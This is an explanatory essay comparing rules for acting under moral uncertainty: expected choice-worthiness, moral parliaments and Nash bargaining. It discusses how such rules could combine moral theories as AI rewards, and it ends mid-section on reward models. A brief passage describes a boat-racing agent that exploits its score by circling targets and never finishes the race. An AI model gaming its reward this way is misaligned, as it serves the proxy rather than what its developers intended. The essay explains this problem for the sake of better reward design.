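# Implementing moral compromise in AI systems with reward ensembles, voting subagents and simulated deliberation

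## Moral uncertainty and the proposals for compromise

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is correct, rather than about the facts. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who can spend £20 either on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She may know all of this and still not know whether she has a duty to buy the nets. Catholic theologians argued about related problems in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, but analytic philosophers took up the subject in earnest only towards the end of the twentieth. Some philosophers propose that an uncertain person should act on a compromise among the theories she finds plausible, of the sort that representatives of those theories might reach in a parliament or by bargaining. AI researchers have borrowed this idea because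 philosophers do not agree on which moral theory to build into machines that make morally loaded choices.

### One dinner and three rules

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. The pie would do most for her own welfare and the curry least. She has some credence in each of four moral views. A credence is the probability a person assigns to a moral theory, and a person's credences sum to one.

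| View | Credence | Pork pie | Linguine with clams | Lentil curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare: only human welfare counts | 40% | permissible | wrong | wrong |
| Vertebrate Welfare: pigs count too, clams hardly at all | 30% | wrong | permissible | wrong |
| Animal Welfare: all animals count | 10% | wrong | wrong | permissible |
| No Pork: eating pork is never permissible | 20% | wrong | permissible | permissible |

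The simplest rule, My Favourite Theory, is to follow the theory in which one has the highest credence. For Kira that is Human Welfare, so she orders the pie even though she is 60% sure that ordering it is wrong. The rule also depends on how one counts theories. Suppose someone has 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten slightly different versions, and 10% in egoism. Each version then has 9%, so egoism becomes the favourite, and the person may have to do something they are 90% sure is impermissible.

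My Favourite Option avoids this by adding up credence for each option. Kira picks the dish most likely to be permissible, which is the linguine at 50%, ahead of the pie at 40% and the curry at 30%. The rule selects the linguine without considering how much is at stake. On Human Welfare the three dinners differ by a little pleasure, whereas on Animal Welfare two of them involve the slaughter of creatures that matter morally.

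Maximising expected choice-worthiness, or MEC, brings the stakes in. Choice-worthiness is the score a moral theory gives an option, and the rule is to choose the option $a$ with the highest credence-weighted sum

$$\sum_i p_i \, CW_i(a)$$

where $p_i$ is the credence in theory $i$ and $CW_i(a)$ is that theory's score for the option. Newberry and Ord give no scores for the dinners and say only that MEC would plausibly favour the curry. Some made-up scores show how that could happen.

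| View | Pork pie | Linguine | Curry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare (40%) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | −20 | 2 | 1 |
| Animal Welfare (10%) | −20 | −20 | 1 |
| No Pork (20%) | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| Credence-weighted sum | −16.8 | −0.6 | 0.8 |

Curry comes first, even though Kira has only 30% credence that it is permissible. This result depends on a single cell, because the linguine would win if its score under Animal Welfare were any higher than −6.

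### Domination by stakes, and scores without a common unit

In that table, a view with 10% credence determined the choice between linguine and curry because its score for linguine was bad enough. If the score were sufficiently worse, any credence above zero would be enough. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for this domination by stakes, in which a theory with little credence determines the outcome because its scores, positive or negative, are very large.

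MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that does someone mild harm. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, which scores lying at 9.99 and not lying at 0, and 1% in an absolutist theory on which no consequences could justify a lie. If the absolutist score for lying is minus infinity, maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) rules out the lie, even if his credence in absolutism is only one in a billion. At 1% credence, any finite score below about −989 also rules it out.

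They still defend MEC. Their main reply is that tiny probabilities of enormous value also cause trouble in ordinary decision theory, since one cannot give zero probability to an infinitely good heaven that only churchgoers enter. They argue that whatever solves the problem there will probably solve it for MEC too. They add that one could read absolutism as only ranking options, without saying how much better one is than another, or could put the two theories on a common scale by equating the badness of lying instead of the value of a life. The parallel with ordinary decision theory seems fair, but it does not much help an engineer who has to write the numbers down and let a program add them.

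Most people want some sensitivity to stakes, though. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) imagine someone with 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% that it is morally on a par with cannibalism, who only slightly prefers the taste of meat. Abstaining from meat looks sensible. Their other example, Heiyau, is almost sure that insects are not sentient but devotes nearly all her time and money to helping them, because about 10<sup>19</sup> are alive at any moment. That looks like too much, although Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not think she is clearly making a mistake.

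MEC also requires the theories' scores to share a unit, and MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend the rule only for cases where they do. For many pairs of theories, it is hard to say what that unit would be. For example, it is hard to say how much lost welfare equals one breach of an absolute ban on pork. No method of making such comparisons is widely accepted, and philosophers disagree about whether they are possible even in principle.

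One workaround is variance normalisation, which rescales each theory's scores to the same spread before combining them. This gives the theories roughly equal influence before they are weighted by credence, so a theory no longer gains influence by using very large numbers. But the verdict can then depend on options that nobody would choose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker who receives three serious applications and a proposal to inject rats with randomly selected chemicals. Although another application is at least as good as the rat proposal on every theory he takes seriously, adding the rat proposal widens the spread of scores on the theory that gives rats moral status. After rescaling, that theory has less influence over the choice among the other three. They point out that leaving such dominated options out when measuring the spread would prevent this.

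### The moral parliament

In Newberry and Ord's alternative, a theory's power comes only from its credence. Nick Bostrom first suggested the idea in 2006 and developed it with Ord.

Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its credence. Kira's parliament has 100 members: 40 for Human Welfare, 30 for Vertebrate Welfare, 10 for Animal Welfare and 20 for No Pork. The delegates then negotiate, and may trade votes on different motions, propose new options or agree to back a compromise. After that, each delegate casts one vote on each motion. Newberry and Ord tentatively favour proportional chances voting, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

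The lottery gives delegates a reason to negotiate. Under plurality voting, where the option with the most votes wins, a party with 51 of 100 delegates dominates, because it gets its first choice every time and has no need to negotiate. Under a lottery, the same party faces a 49% chance of an outcome it may detest, so it has reason to look for an option that everyone can accept. The drawback is that a lottery will occasionally pick an option that almost no delegate supported. Newberry and Ord therefore propose that the delegates negotiate and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide, but that the option with the most votes then wins. A real parliament could not sustain this deception for long, but it is possible here because the delegates are imaginary and can be stipulated never to discover it.

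A theory on which every decision is momentous gets no extra delegates for that, so it has no obvious way to dominate the others because of its high stakes. Its delegates can only choose which decisions to use their existing bargaining power on.

For Kira, Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on curry because no delegate strongly objects to it, though they concede that the case has too little structure for a formal verdict. This may not happen, because curry is the last choice of the 40 Human Welfare delegates. They prefer any lottery that gives the pie some chance, with the other dishes making up the rest, to curry for certain, so they have no reason to vote for curry unless someone offers them a concession on another motion. If nobody does, the 30 Vertebrate Welfare delegates vote for linguine, the 10 Animal Welfare delegates vote for curry, and the 20 No Pork delegates would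 be content with either. If those 20 choose curry, the pie wins the plurality vote that the delegates did not know was coming, with 40 votes against 30 each for linguine and curry. Had they known, the 60 opponents of pork would have had every reason to agree on one dish. They had much less reason to do so while they believed in the lottery, since the pie's chance would be 40% however they divided their own votes. The device can therefore fail when negotiation hasn't produced a shared option, though it works well once there is one.

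Newberry and Ord acknowledge other costs, including that separate votes can produce intransitive verdicts. They also treat the parliament as a family of proposals, since real parliaments differ in nearly all their rules and political theorists have not agreed on the best ones. Procedures called parliaments can therefore behave very differently. Even MEC is a parliament, one in which delegates score every option honestly and may not negotiate, and the option with the highest total wins.

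### Bargaining and proportional shares

Bargaining theory, a branch of economics, offers a way to calculate a compromise without having to imagine a debate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the moral theories as the parties to a bargain. The calculation takes each theory's scores for the available options, the credences, and a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. The Nash bargaining solution, which takes its name from the mathematician John Nash, is the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. In the version for moral uncertainty, each gain carries the theory's credence as an exponent:

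$$\prod_i \bigl(u_i(a) - d_i\bigr)^{p_i}$$

Here $u_i(a)$ is theory $i$'s score for option $a$, and $d_i$ is its score at the disagreement point. Because the gains are multiplied, an option that gives one theory no gain has a product of zero, however much the others gain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider two theories that score three options (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), with a disagreement point of (0, 0). The solution is the middle option for any credence in the first theory between 0.3 and 0.7. The method needs no common unit, because multiplying one theory's scores by a thousand would increase every product by the same factor and leave the solution unchanged.

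The disagreement point, meaning the outcome if bargaining fails, is hard to specify for moral theories. When two people bargain, there is usually some fact about what happens if the talks fail, but theories do not actually negotiate, so somebody has to choose that outcome. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates, including the worst available score on each theory, a lottery that selects each theory's top-ranked option with a probability equal to the credence in that theory, and a fixed default such as doing nothing. The choice matters because a party that loses little when talks fail can hold out for more. If the disagreement point is disastrous according to the high-credence theory and barely worse than the alternatives according to the low-credence one, the Nash solution can select the option that the low-credence theory ranks highest. Bargaining therefore makes it harder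 for a theory to dominate because of its high stakes, but does not rule this out.

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (*Ergo*, 2025), Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant propose a different disagreement point. They start from Proportionality, the idea that someone with x% credence in a theory should use x% of her resources as that theory recommends. A donor torn between deworming programmes and soup kitchens would split her money according to her credences. Many philanthropists already do something like this.

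Splitting can be wasteful, however. Suppose Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people makes the world better, and in anti-natalism, on which creating people is gravely wrong. If she gives half her money to a fertility initiative and half to contraception, the two cancel out. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore treat the proportional split as the starting point and let the theories' representatives make contracts from there. In their example, each theory assigns a score of 10 to spending everything on its favoured cause, −10 to spending everything on the opposed cause, and 3 to spending everything on malaria prevention. The split is worth 0 to both sides. Malaria prevention gives each side a gain of 3, and no other division of the money gives a higher product of gains than the resulting 9. Where no contract would benefit both parties, as with deworming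 and soup kitchens, the proportional split stands.

Most actions can't be divided as easily as money. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest picking one theory at random to decide, with each theory's chance equal to its credence, and letting the theories' representatives make deals before the draw. This comes close to Newberry and Ord's voting rule. In one case, 10 giraffes and 20 canaries are trapped in separate mineshafts, and two theories disagree about which shaft to protect from flooding. Protecting neither shaft saves 60% of each group, which ranks higher under both theories than a coin toss between the two rescues, so the representatives agree on it.

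Sometimes no deal between moral theories is possible. If a person has 10% credence that she should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, and 90% credence that she must not, the lottery leaves a 10% chance that she pushes him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to choose the action most likely to win the lottery. This removes the randomness, but in a series of such cases with two theories, she would follow the theory with more credence every time.

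### From moral theories to machine learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number, called the reward, and the training procedure makes actions that led to high rewards more likely. The system's policy is the rule it learns for choosing an action in each situation. In a board game or a simulated world, a programmer can write the reward as a formula. Nobody can write a formula for a good chatbot answer, so developers typically show people pairs of answers, record which they prefer, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences. The reward model scores the first system's outputs, and developers use those scores as the reward.

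A reward, like choice-worthiness, assigns a number to an option. A programmer can in principle write several moral theories as rewards, but she then has to combine them, which is a version of Kira's problem. Reinforcement learning also strongly optimizes whatever the reward measures, even if that isn't what the programmer intended. In one boat-racing game, the score came from hitting targets along the course. An agent trained on that score learned to circle through the same three targets, crashing into other boats and setting itself on fire, and never finished the race. An agent trained on a flawed moral score could go wrong in the same way, and if it has only one score, there is nothing to catch the error.

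Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral reasoning into software, had encountered the disagreement among moral theories well before this. Many philosophers would reject whichever theory the researchers chose to program. By 2017 the field had a proposal for a machine that would assign credences to several theories and combine their verdicts. It would use a framework by William MacAskill that treats moral uncertainty as a voting problem, with the theories as voters.

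*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide to thinking about existential risks from AI, lists an automated moral parliament among the possible goals for research. Sub-agents within an AI system would submit their decisions to this internal parliament, which would draw on the ethical beliefs of multiple stakeholders to work out what the system should do. In such a parliament, utilitarian delegates might favour replacing humanity with digital minds that make more happiness out of the same resources, while Kantian delegates might insist that nobody may kill people but care less about raising anyone's welfare. The two groups could agree that humans stay and that the system works to make human lives go as well as possible.

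Hendrycks and Mazeika hoped that a parliament would be less likely than a single theory to miss important moral considerations. They also expected this ensemble to be harder to game, because an action that exploited a flaw in one member's judgement would still be judged by the others. An unsure member could ask people for help, and the parliament might restrain a rogue AI agent faster than a human could.

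They sketch this in one paragraph, without specifying a voting rule or a source for the credences. They also use stakeholders' beliefs where Newberry and Ord use one person's credences. A parliament that represents what various people believe may have quite different delegates from one that represents how likely each theory is to be true, since many people may believe an implausible theory. The hope of preventing gaming depends on the members making different mistakes, because an error they all share gets through however many of them vote.

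## How to tell a compromise from a weighted average

Software that combines the scores of several moral theories may carry the name "parliament" or "bargain" and still only add the scores up, using weights that a designer chose beforehand. Since even MEC counts as a parliament of a sort, the name settles very little. It is more informative to change what goes into the procedure and see how the choice responds. "Resisting domination" covers several properties, and each suggests a test:

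1. Multiply all of one theory's scores by ten. If the choice changes, a theory can gain power just by using bigger numbers, which is domination by stakes.
2. Give the theories unequal credences and include an option that does fairly well on both. If the theory with more credence gets its first choice anyway, that is domination by majority.
3. Raise one theory's credence in small steps. Its influence should rise too, roughly in proportion.
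4. Cut one theory's credence to 1%. If it can still block the option that the other 99% supports, a tiny minority has a veto.

A defender of MEC would dispute the first test, because the choice ought to change if the theories really share a unit and the stakes under one of them are now ten times as large. The tests show how a procedure behaves, but people can still disagree about which behaviour they want.

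### Three options and two theories

Suppose an agent has 70% credence in a theory T1 and 30% in a theory T2, and must choose one of three options.

| Option | Score on T1 (70%) | Score on T2 (30%) | Credence-weighted sum | Sum with T2's scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 3.00 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.645 | 1.725 |

The weighted average selects A, which T2 ranks last. Multiplying T2's scores by ten makes it select B, which T1 ranks last. It selects C, the compromise, only if the multiplier is between about 1.5 and 2.9. If nobody can say how many points on T2 one point on T1 is worth, the result depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

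Variance normalisation removes this dependence. The standard deviation of the three scores is 0.42 on T1 and 0.41 on T2, so dividing by it barely changes the relative weights, which come to 69% and 31% whatever units T2 uses. The choice is still A. When there are only two options, normalisation makes the gap between them equally large on every theory, so the choice depends only on credence, and a theory with more than half of it always wins. Researchers have since used this kind of rescaling as a voting rule in trained agents, so the result matters beyond this example.

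Now suppose that the theories' delegates expect a proportional lottery, with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of B. The lottery has an expected score of 0.70 on T1 and 0.30 on T2. C scores higher on both, with 0.75 on T1 and 0.40 on T2, so the delegates have reason to agree on it. Multiplying T2's scores by ten doesn't change this, because C's score of 4 is still higher than the lottery's 3.

A weighted average can also select C, but only if the weight on T1 lies between about 0.44 and 0.62. A designer could set it to 0.55 and report that the system had found a compromise. But in later decisions between only A and B, the same weights would select A every time, and if someone rewrote T2 in different units, the designer would have to retune the weights.

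Some examples do not distinguish a compromise from a weighted average. With the options (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, a credence-weighted average selects the middle option over the same range of credences as the Nash solution, though the average needs a common unit. A test needs a middle option that the average does not select, such as C at credences of 70% and 30%.

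Bargaining is not always better than averaging at finding the middle option, either. C beats the proportional lottery on both theories only while the credence in T1 is between 60% and 75%. Above 75%, T1's delegates prefer the lottery. At equal credences the lottery has an expected score of 0.5 on each theory, so T2's delegates refuse C, which gives them 0.4. The average still selects C at equal credences, because C scores 0.575 and the other options score 0.5. The delegates could still reach a deal if they can agree on a different lottery. The Nash solution in this case is a 75% chance of C and a 25% chance of B, which has an expected score of about 0.56 on T1 and 0.55 on T2.

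The rules also differ in how influence grows with credence. Under the lottery, the expected score for a theory with 30% credence is 30% of the way from its worst score to its best, and any deal its delegates accept gives it more than that. Under the weighted average, influence grows in jumps. With the original scores, the average selects B until the credence in T1 reaches 44%, then C until 62%, and A from there on. T1 therefore gets no more from this choice at 38% credence than at 1%.

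### What the disagreement point does

The Nash solution counts gains from the disagreement point, so a designer can change the result by moving that point, without changing any credence or score. If each theory's disagreement score is the lowest score it gives any option, both disagreement scores are zero here. A and B then each have a product of zero, because A gives T2 no gain and B gives T1 none, and C wins with 0.62.

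So far this gives the same result as bargaining with the proportional lottery as the disagreement point. But with 99% credence in T1 and 1% in T2, A still has a product of zero, while C has 0.75. T2 can therefore veto A at 1% credence, or even at one in a billion, and T1 loses a quarter of its possible score. T2 has no such veto when the lottery is the disagreement point, because with 99% credence in T1 the lottery has an expected score of 0.99 on T1, and T1's delegates would reject C.

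The veto arises mostly because the agent has to pick one option outright. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that an agent may also choose any lottery over the options. The Nash solution at credences of 99% and 1% is then a lottery with a 96% chance of A and a 4% chance of C, and the expected score on T1 is 0.99. This seems about right for a theory with 1% credence. A program that must return one answer from a fixed list without randomising is still subject to the hard veto.

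The maximin rule gives a harsher version. It selects the option whose lowest score on any theory is highest. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a guide to rules for deciding under moral uncertainty, describes this as a kind of moral risk aversion and notes that it is vulnerable to fanaticism. The rule ignores credence, so a single far-fetched theory on which an otherwise good action is horrific can block that action.

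The worst score also depends on which other options are on the list. Suppose we add an option D that scores −50 on T1 and 0 on T2. Nobody would choose D, because A dominates it, scoring higher on T1 and no lower on T2. But D lowers T1's worst score to −50. With credences of 70% and 30%, the Nash product is now 15.5 for B and 11.9 for C, so B wins, even though it is the first choice of the theory with less credence. This happens because T1's delegates would lose so much if talks failed that they accept almost anything. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt recommend finding the worst score among the undominated options only, which would exclude D and make C win again.

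They also derive the exact condition under which a theory with very little credence wins outright. With only A and B available and 1% credence in T2, B wins if a failure to agree would score below −99 on T1 and 0 on T2. The large number is in the disagreement point, and B itself doesn't have to be astronomically good, so a reader checking the theories' scores for fanaticism would probably not look in the right place.

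| Rule, choosing one of A, B and C | Credences 70/30 | 70/30, T2's scores × 10 | Credences 99/1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence-weighted average | A | B | A |
| The same after variance normalisation | A | A | A |
| Nash, from the proportional lottery | C | C | no deal, so A with a 99% chance |
| Nash, from each theory's worst score | C | C | C |

### Straight lines and middle options

Newberry and Ord use a diagram to argue that MEC has trouble with compromises in general. Each option is a point, with its score on one theory along the horizontal axis and its score on the other along the vertical. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. MEC chooses the first option that such a line touches as it slides from the far top right towards the bottom left.

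Newberry and Ord imagine two options that are each excellent on one theory and barely conscionable on the other, much like A and B. Many people would say that neither will do, and that an option reasonably good on both theories would be more appropriate. But if this middle option lies below the straight line from A to B, the sliding line reaches A or B first, whatever its slope, so no set of credences or exchange rate between the theories makes MEC choose it. A middle option above the line can win, but only for a limited range of slopes. C lies above the line because its scores add up to 1.15, while the scores at every point on the line add up to 1. It wins at the slopes that correspond to weights from 0.44 to 0.62.

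The argument is weaker if the agent may use lotteries. An option E that scores 0.6 on T1 and 0.3 on T2 is below the line. A lottery with a 65% chance of A and a 35% chance of B has expected scores of 0.65 and 0.35, so it beats E on both theories. For every option below the line, some lottery between A and B does the same. Bargaining delegates would not choose E either, because they could all do better, so MEC's failure to select it is not a disadvantage.

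When lotteries between options are allowed, every efficient compromise is the best choice according to some weighted average. A compromise is efficient if no other option or lottery is at least as good on every theory and better on one. Lotteries fill in the space between the options, so the set of attainable score pairs is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Any efficient point of a convex set lies on a straight line with the whole set on one side, and the slope of that line gives weights for which the point has the highest weighted sum.

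How much this weakens Newberry and Ord's case depends on whether a lottery is an acceptable substitute for a compromise. It is acceptable by the theories' own expected scores, but after the draw the agent does either A or B, each of which is barely conscionable on one theory. Someone who objects to doing such a thing at all has no reason to object less because it was chosen by lot. The mathematics also relies on every theory evaluating gambles by expected score, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge is not true of all moral theories.

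### A bargain as an average with moving weights

If every efficient outcome maximises some weighted average, so does the Nash solution, and it is possible to work out which one. The credence-weighted Nash product is highest where its logarithm is highest, so the solution maximises

$$\sum_i p_i \log(u_i - d_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the credence in theory $i$, $u_i$ its score and $d_i$ its score at the disagreement point. Let $u^*$ be the solution, and suppose that the attainable set is convex. A small step from $u^*$ towards any other attainable point $u$ cannot increase the sum, since $u^*$ would not then be the maximum. The derivative of each term is $p_i/(u_i^* - d_i)$, so

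$$\sum_i \frac{p_i}{u_i^* - d_i}\,(u_i - u_i^*) \le 0.$$

In other words, no attainable point has a higher weighted sum than $u^*$ when the weight on theory $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{p_i}{u_i^* - d_i}.$$

A theory's weight is its credence divided by its gain from the deal, so the less it has gained so far, the more it counts at the margin. Multiplying a theory's scores by ten multiplies its gain by ten and divides its weight by ten, so the rescaling has no effect.

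In the example with the disagreement point at (0, 0), the solution is C even when lotteries are available. The weights are 0.7/0.75 = 0.93 for T1 and 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 for T2, so T1 has 55% of the total weight. That share required no tuning and is within the range where a weighted average selects C.

If the delegates start from the proportional lottery and can bargain over lotteries too, the solution changes slightly. Because T1 has greater credence, it gets a little more than it would under C, and the delegates settle on an 88.5% chance of C and an 11.5% chance of A. The gains are about 0.079 on T1 and 0.054 on T2, which gives T1 61.5% of the weight. At exactly this weight, A, C and every lottery between them have the same weighted sum, so a weighted average gives no reason to choose one over another, whereas the Nash product is highest for only one of them.

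Without lotteries, the equivalence can fail. If the agent has to pick A, B or C outright, the delegates still agree on C, with gains of 0.05 and 0.10. The formula then gives weights of 14 and 3, and an average with those weights selects A instead of C.

One observed choice cannot show whether a system bargains or averages, at least where lotteries are available, because some weighted average would have made the same choice. In an average, the designer fixes the weights in advance, whatever the options are, while in a Nash bargain the weights depend on the options, the scale of the scores and the disagreement point. A tester therefore has to vary those three things and check whether any single set of weights could account for all the results.

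Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that bargaining is not a form of MEC, because it violates Independence, an axiom of expected utility theory. Suppose that credence is split equally and only A and B are available, with the disagreement point at (0, 0). A and B each have a Nash product of zero, but a coin toss between them has a product of 0.5, so bargaining ranks the coin toss above both. A weighted average can never rank a lottery above all of its possible outcomes.

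### One parliament under several rules

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built a Moral Parliament Tool in which delegates representing different worldviews divide a budget among up to 19 hypothetical charitable projects. Users can keep the same delegates and change the rule for dividing the budget. Each worldview is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 for how much various things matter, such as justice, the welfare of shrimp, or people who do not exist yet. Each project has a scale, a set of possible outcomes with probabilities, and a breakdown of who and what it benefits. The tool uses this information to calculate how strongly each worldview supports each project.

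In one demonstration, Rethink Priorities modelled the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. It gave about two-thirds of the seats to various utilitarian worldviews, in line with a 2019 survey. The parliament had to divide money among nine projects: three in global health and development, three in animal welfare and three in global catastrophic risk, a category that included AI risk.

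| Rule | Allocation |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | strongly towards global catastrophic risk |
| MEC | shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked choice voting | shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | spread across causes, with little for the standard health projects |
| Moral Marketplace and Nash bargaining | the widest spread, almost the same under both |

The credences, worldviews and projects were the same each time. The table shows that the choice of rule can matter as much as the credences do. It is not advice on where to donate, because Rethink Priorities invented the projects and its staff found it hard to agree on the numbers even after many hours of discussion.

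A wide spread of funding can result from diminishing returns rather than compromise. According to Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, the tool assumes by default that a project's value grows with the square root of its funding. Funding several projects is then the best choice under a single worldview, so even My Favourite Theory divides the money. With diminishing returns switched off, My Favourite Theory gives everything to the favourite worldview's top project.

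Negotiation also contributes little to the result under Nash bargaining. The Moral Marketplace is the proportional split from which Kaczmarek and colleagues start their bargaining. The tool uses it as the disagreement point for the Nash rule, so the two can differ only where the delegates find a deal that benefits everyone. Such deals were somewhat rare. Delegates for two worldviews with different first choices can agree on a shared second choice only if each considers it more than half as good as their favourite. C fails this condition at equal credences because it scores only 0.4 on T2. Most of the spread therefore comes from proportional shares, which protect a minority without any bargaining.

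In approval voting, each delegate approves every allocation it supports at least 80% as much as its ideal one, and the allocation with the most approvals wins. Because the threshold is relative, rescaling doesn't affect the result. Among the three options, this rule would select A at credences of 70% and 30%, because C falls just short of the threshold on T1. If the threshold were below 40%, every delegate would approve C and it would win. The compromise therefore depends on a threshold unrelated to credence, which Rethink Priorities lets users adjust with a slider.

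The tool also includes an experiment that raises the scale of one project tenfold, which resembles the rescaling test but is not the same. The project is the Cassandra Fund, which campaigns for laws against existential threats. In a parliament with equal numbers of delegates for every worldview, the fund did poorly at first under MEC, Nash bargaining and approval voting. Rethink Priorities found that after the increase, MEC and Nash bargaining favoured the fund, but approval voting still did not.

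This result does not show that the Nash rule is vulnerable to large numbers. The experiment made one project better according to every worldview that cares about what it does, which changed many of those worldviews' rankings. The rescaling test instead raises all of one theory's scores together, so its ranking stays the same. A footnote in the tool's guide suggests that Nash bargaining also faces the problem of comparing theories, because it multiplies their gains. This seems to be a mistake for the Nash product, since Kaczmarek and colleagues confirm with their charity example that rescaling one theory's scores leaves the choice unchanged.

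### The case for averaging

The choice between A, B and C makes averaging look worse than it is, because it is a single choice. Over many decisions on a common scale, an average follows the theory with less credence whenever the stakes on that theory are high enough. With 70% credence in T1 and 30% in T2, the average picks the better of two options according to T2 whenever the difference between them is more than 7/3 times as large on T2 as on T1. In the long run, the average may therefore follow each theory in the decisions that matter most according to that theory.

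Votes can also produce cyclic preferences, which an average avoids if its weights and scales stay fixed from one decision to the next. Newberry and Ord consider three theories with a third of the credence each. The first ranks three options X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. In separate votes, X beats Y by two-thirds to one-third, Y beats Z by the same margin, and Z beats X. A fixed average cannot produce this cycle because it gives each option a single total. A variance-normalised average can if the agent recalculates the normalisation for each pair of options. The gap between the two options is then equally large on every theory, so the average gives the same results as the three votes.

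Incoherence can lead to choices that are worse according to every theory involved. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in two moral theories. The utilitarian theory slightly favours killing the one person and strongly favours spending the money on reducing extinction risk. The common-sense theory strongly opposes killing and slightly favours giving the money to homeless people.

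| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Support the homeless | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

The first number in each pair is the utilitarian score and the second the common-sense score. If Jenny treats the two questions as one decision, the Nash solution is to let two die and fund extinction risk, which is nearly the best outcome on both theories. If she takes them one at a time, the theories rank the options in opposite orders on each question, and the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin for each, which gives an expected score of zero on both theories. Averaging the scores selects the (9, 9) outcome either way, because on each question one theory has 19 points at stake and the other has one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call bargaining's sensitivity to how the questions are grouped the problem of small worlds, and regard it as one of two main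 objections to bargaining.

Their other objection is about risk. A Nash bargain will often divide a charitable budget between two causes where an average would put everything into one, and this appeals to many donors. But the Nash product depends only on each theory's expected score. If returns do not diminish, it ranks dividing the money 70–30 equal to a lottery that gives the first cause a 70% chance of the whole sum and the second a 30% chance. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to divide their donations would be just as happy with the lottery. Worse, the rule can favour an action that will turn out either extremely well or extremely badly on every theory as readily as one that is safe on all of them.

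It may also be impossible to avoid fanaticism without introducing another defect. Newberry and Ord cite a result from Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis that every approach to uncertainty has one of three defects: it is reckless, which corresponds to fanaticism; it is timid, refusing to accept a minutely lower probability of a payoff however much larger the payoff becomes; or its verdicts are intransitive across choices, like the votes on X, Y and Z. Beckstead proved this for uncertainty about the facts. Newberry and Ord extend it to moral uncertainty, where they treat intransitivity as almost necessary for avoiding fanaticism. They still think the parliament is worth developing, and suggest investigating timid approaches too.

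Once the theories' scores have been normalised, MEC and bargaining differ much less in practice. Neither needs a prior exchange rate between theories, and both can respond to stakes in a limited sense, by giving a theory more influence over the issues that matter most by its own standards. A designer can also make either one ignore options that nobody would choose. Bargaining is still slightly better at resisting fanaticism, though Greaves and Cotton-Barratt were unsure whether fanaticism is a fault.

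Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in their 2019 draft that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of MEC, and they still favoured MEC in the abstract of their 2023 working paper. In the article published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024, they report that bargaining and normalised MEC both do many of the things bargaining's supporters hoped for, and that which is better is an open question. The article retains the problem of small worlds and the worry about randomising, as Kaczmarek and colleagues make clear in their replies to it, so the change seems to be in how much weight Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give these objections. However, in a one-off choice between A, B and C, normalised MEC still selects A and leaves T2 with nothing.

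## Training on several rewards by adding them up

When developers want an AI system to serve several values, they usually score each value separately, multiply every score by a weight, and add the results into one reward. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, describe this as the common practice for language models. If the scores come from moral theories and the weights are credences, training on the sum implements MEC. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, make this explicit. In their setup, the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and ending up in state $s'$ is

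$$R(s,a,s') = \sum_i p_i \, CW_i(s,a,s')$$

with $p_i$ and $CW_i$ as in the MEC formula. A reinforcement learning agent makes many choices in a row, and training maximises the expected total of its rewards. The expected total of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the expected totals, so training favours the policy with the highest expected choice-worthiness over the whole sequence. This only works if every theory discounts the future at the same rate. If one theory counts later welfare in full and another counts it at half, no single discount rate suits both.

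The method is appealing largely because it needs no new algorithm, but like MEC, it requires the theories' scores to be in a common unit. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that if one theory's scores are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second theory gets undue weight.

### Where a learned score gets its scale

If the scores come from reward models trained on people's choices between pairs of responses, nobody picks the unit at all. The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives. It assumes that each response has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability $P$ of a person preferring response 1 to response 2 depends on the difference between their scores:

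$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_1-r_2=\ln\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

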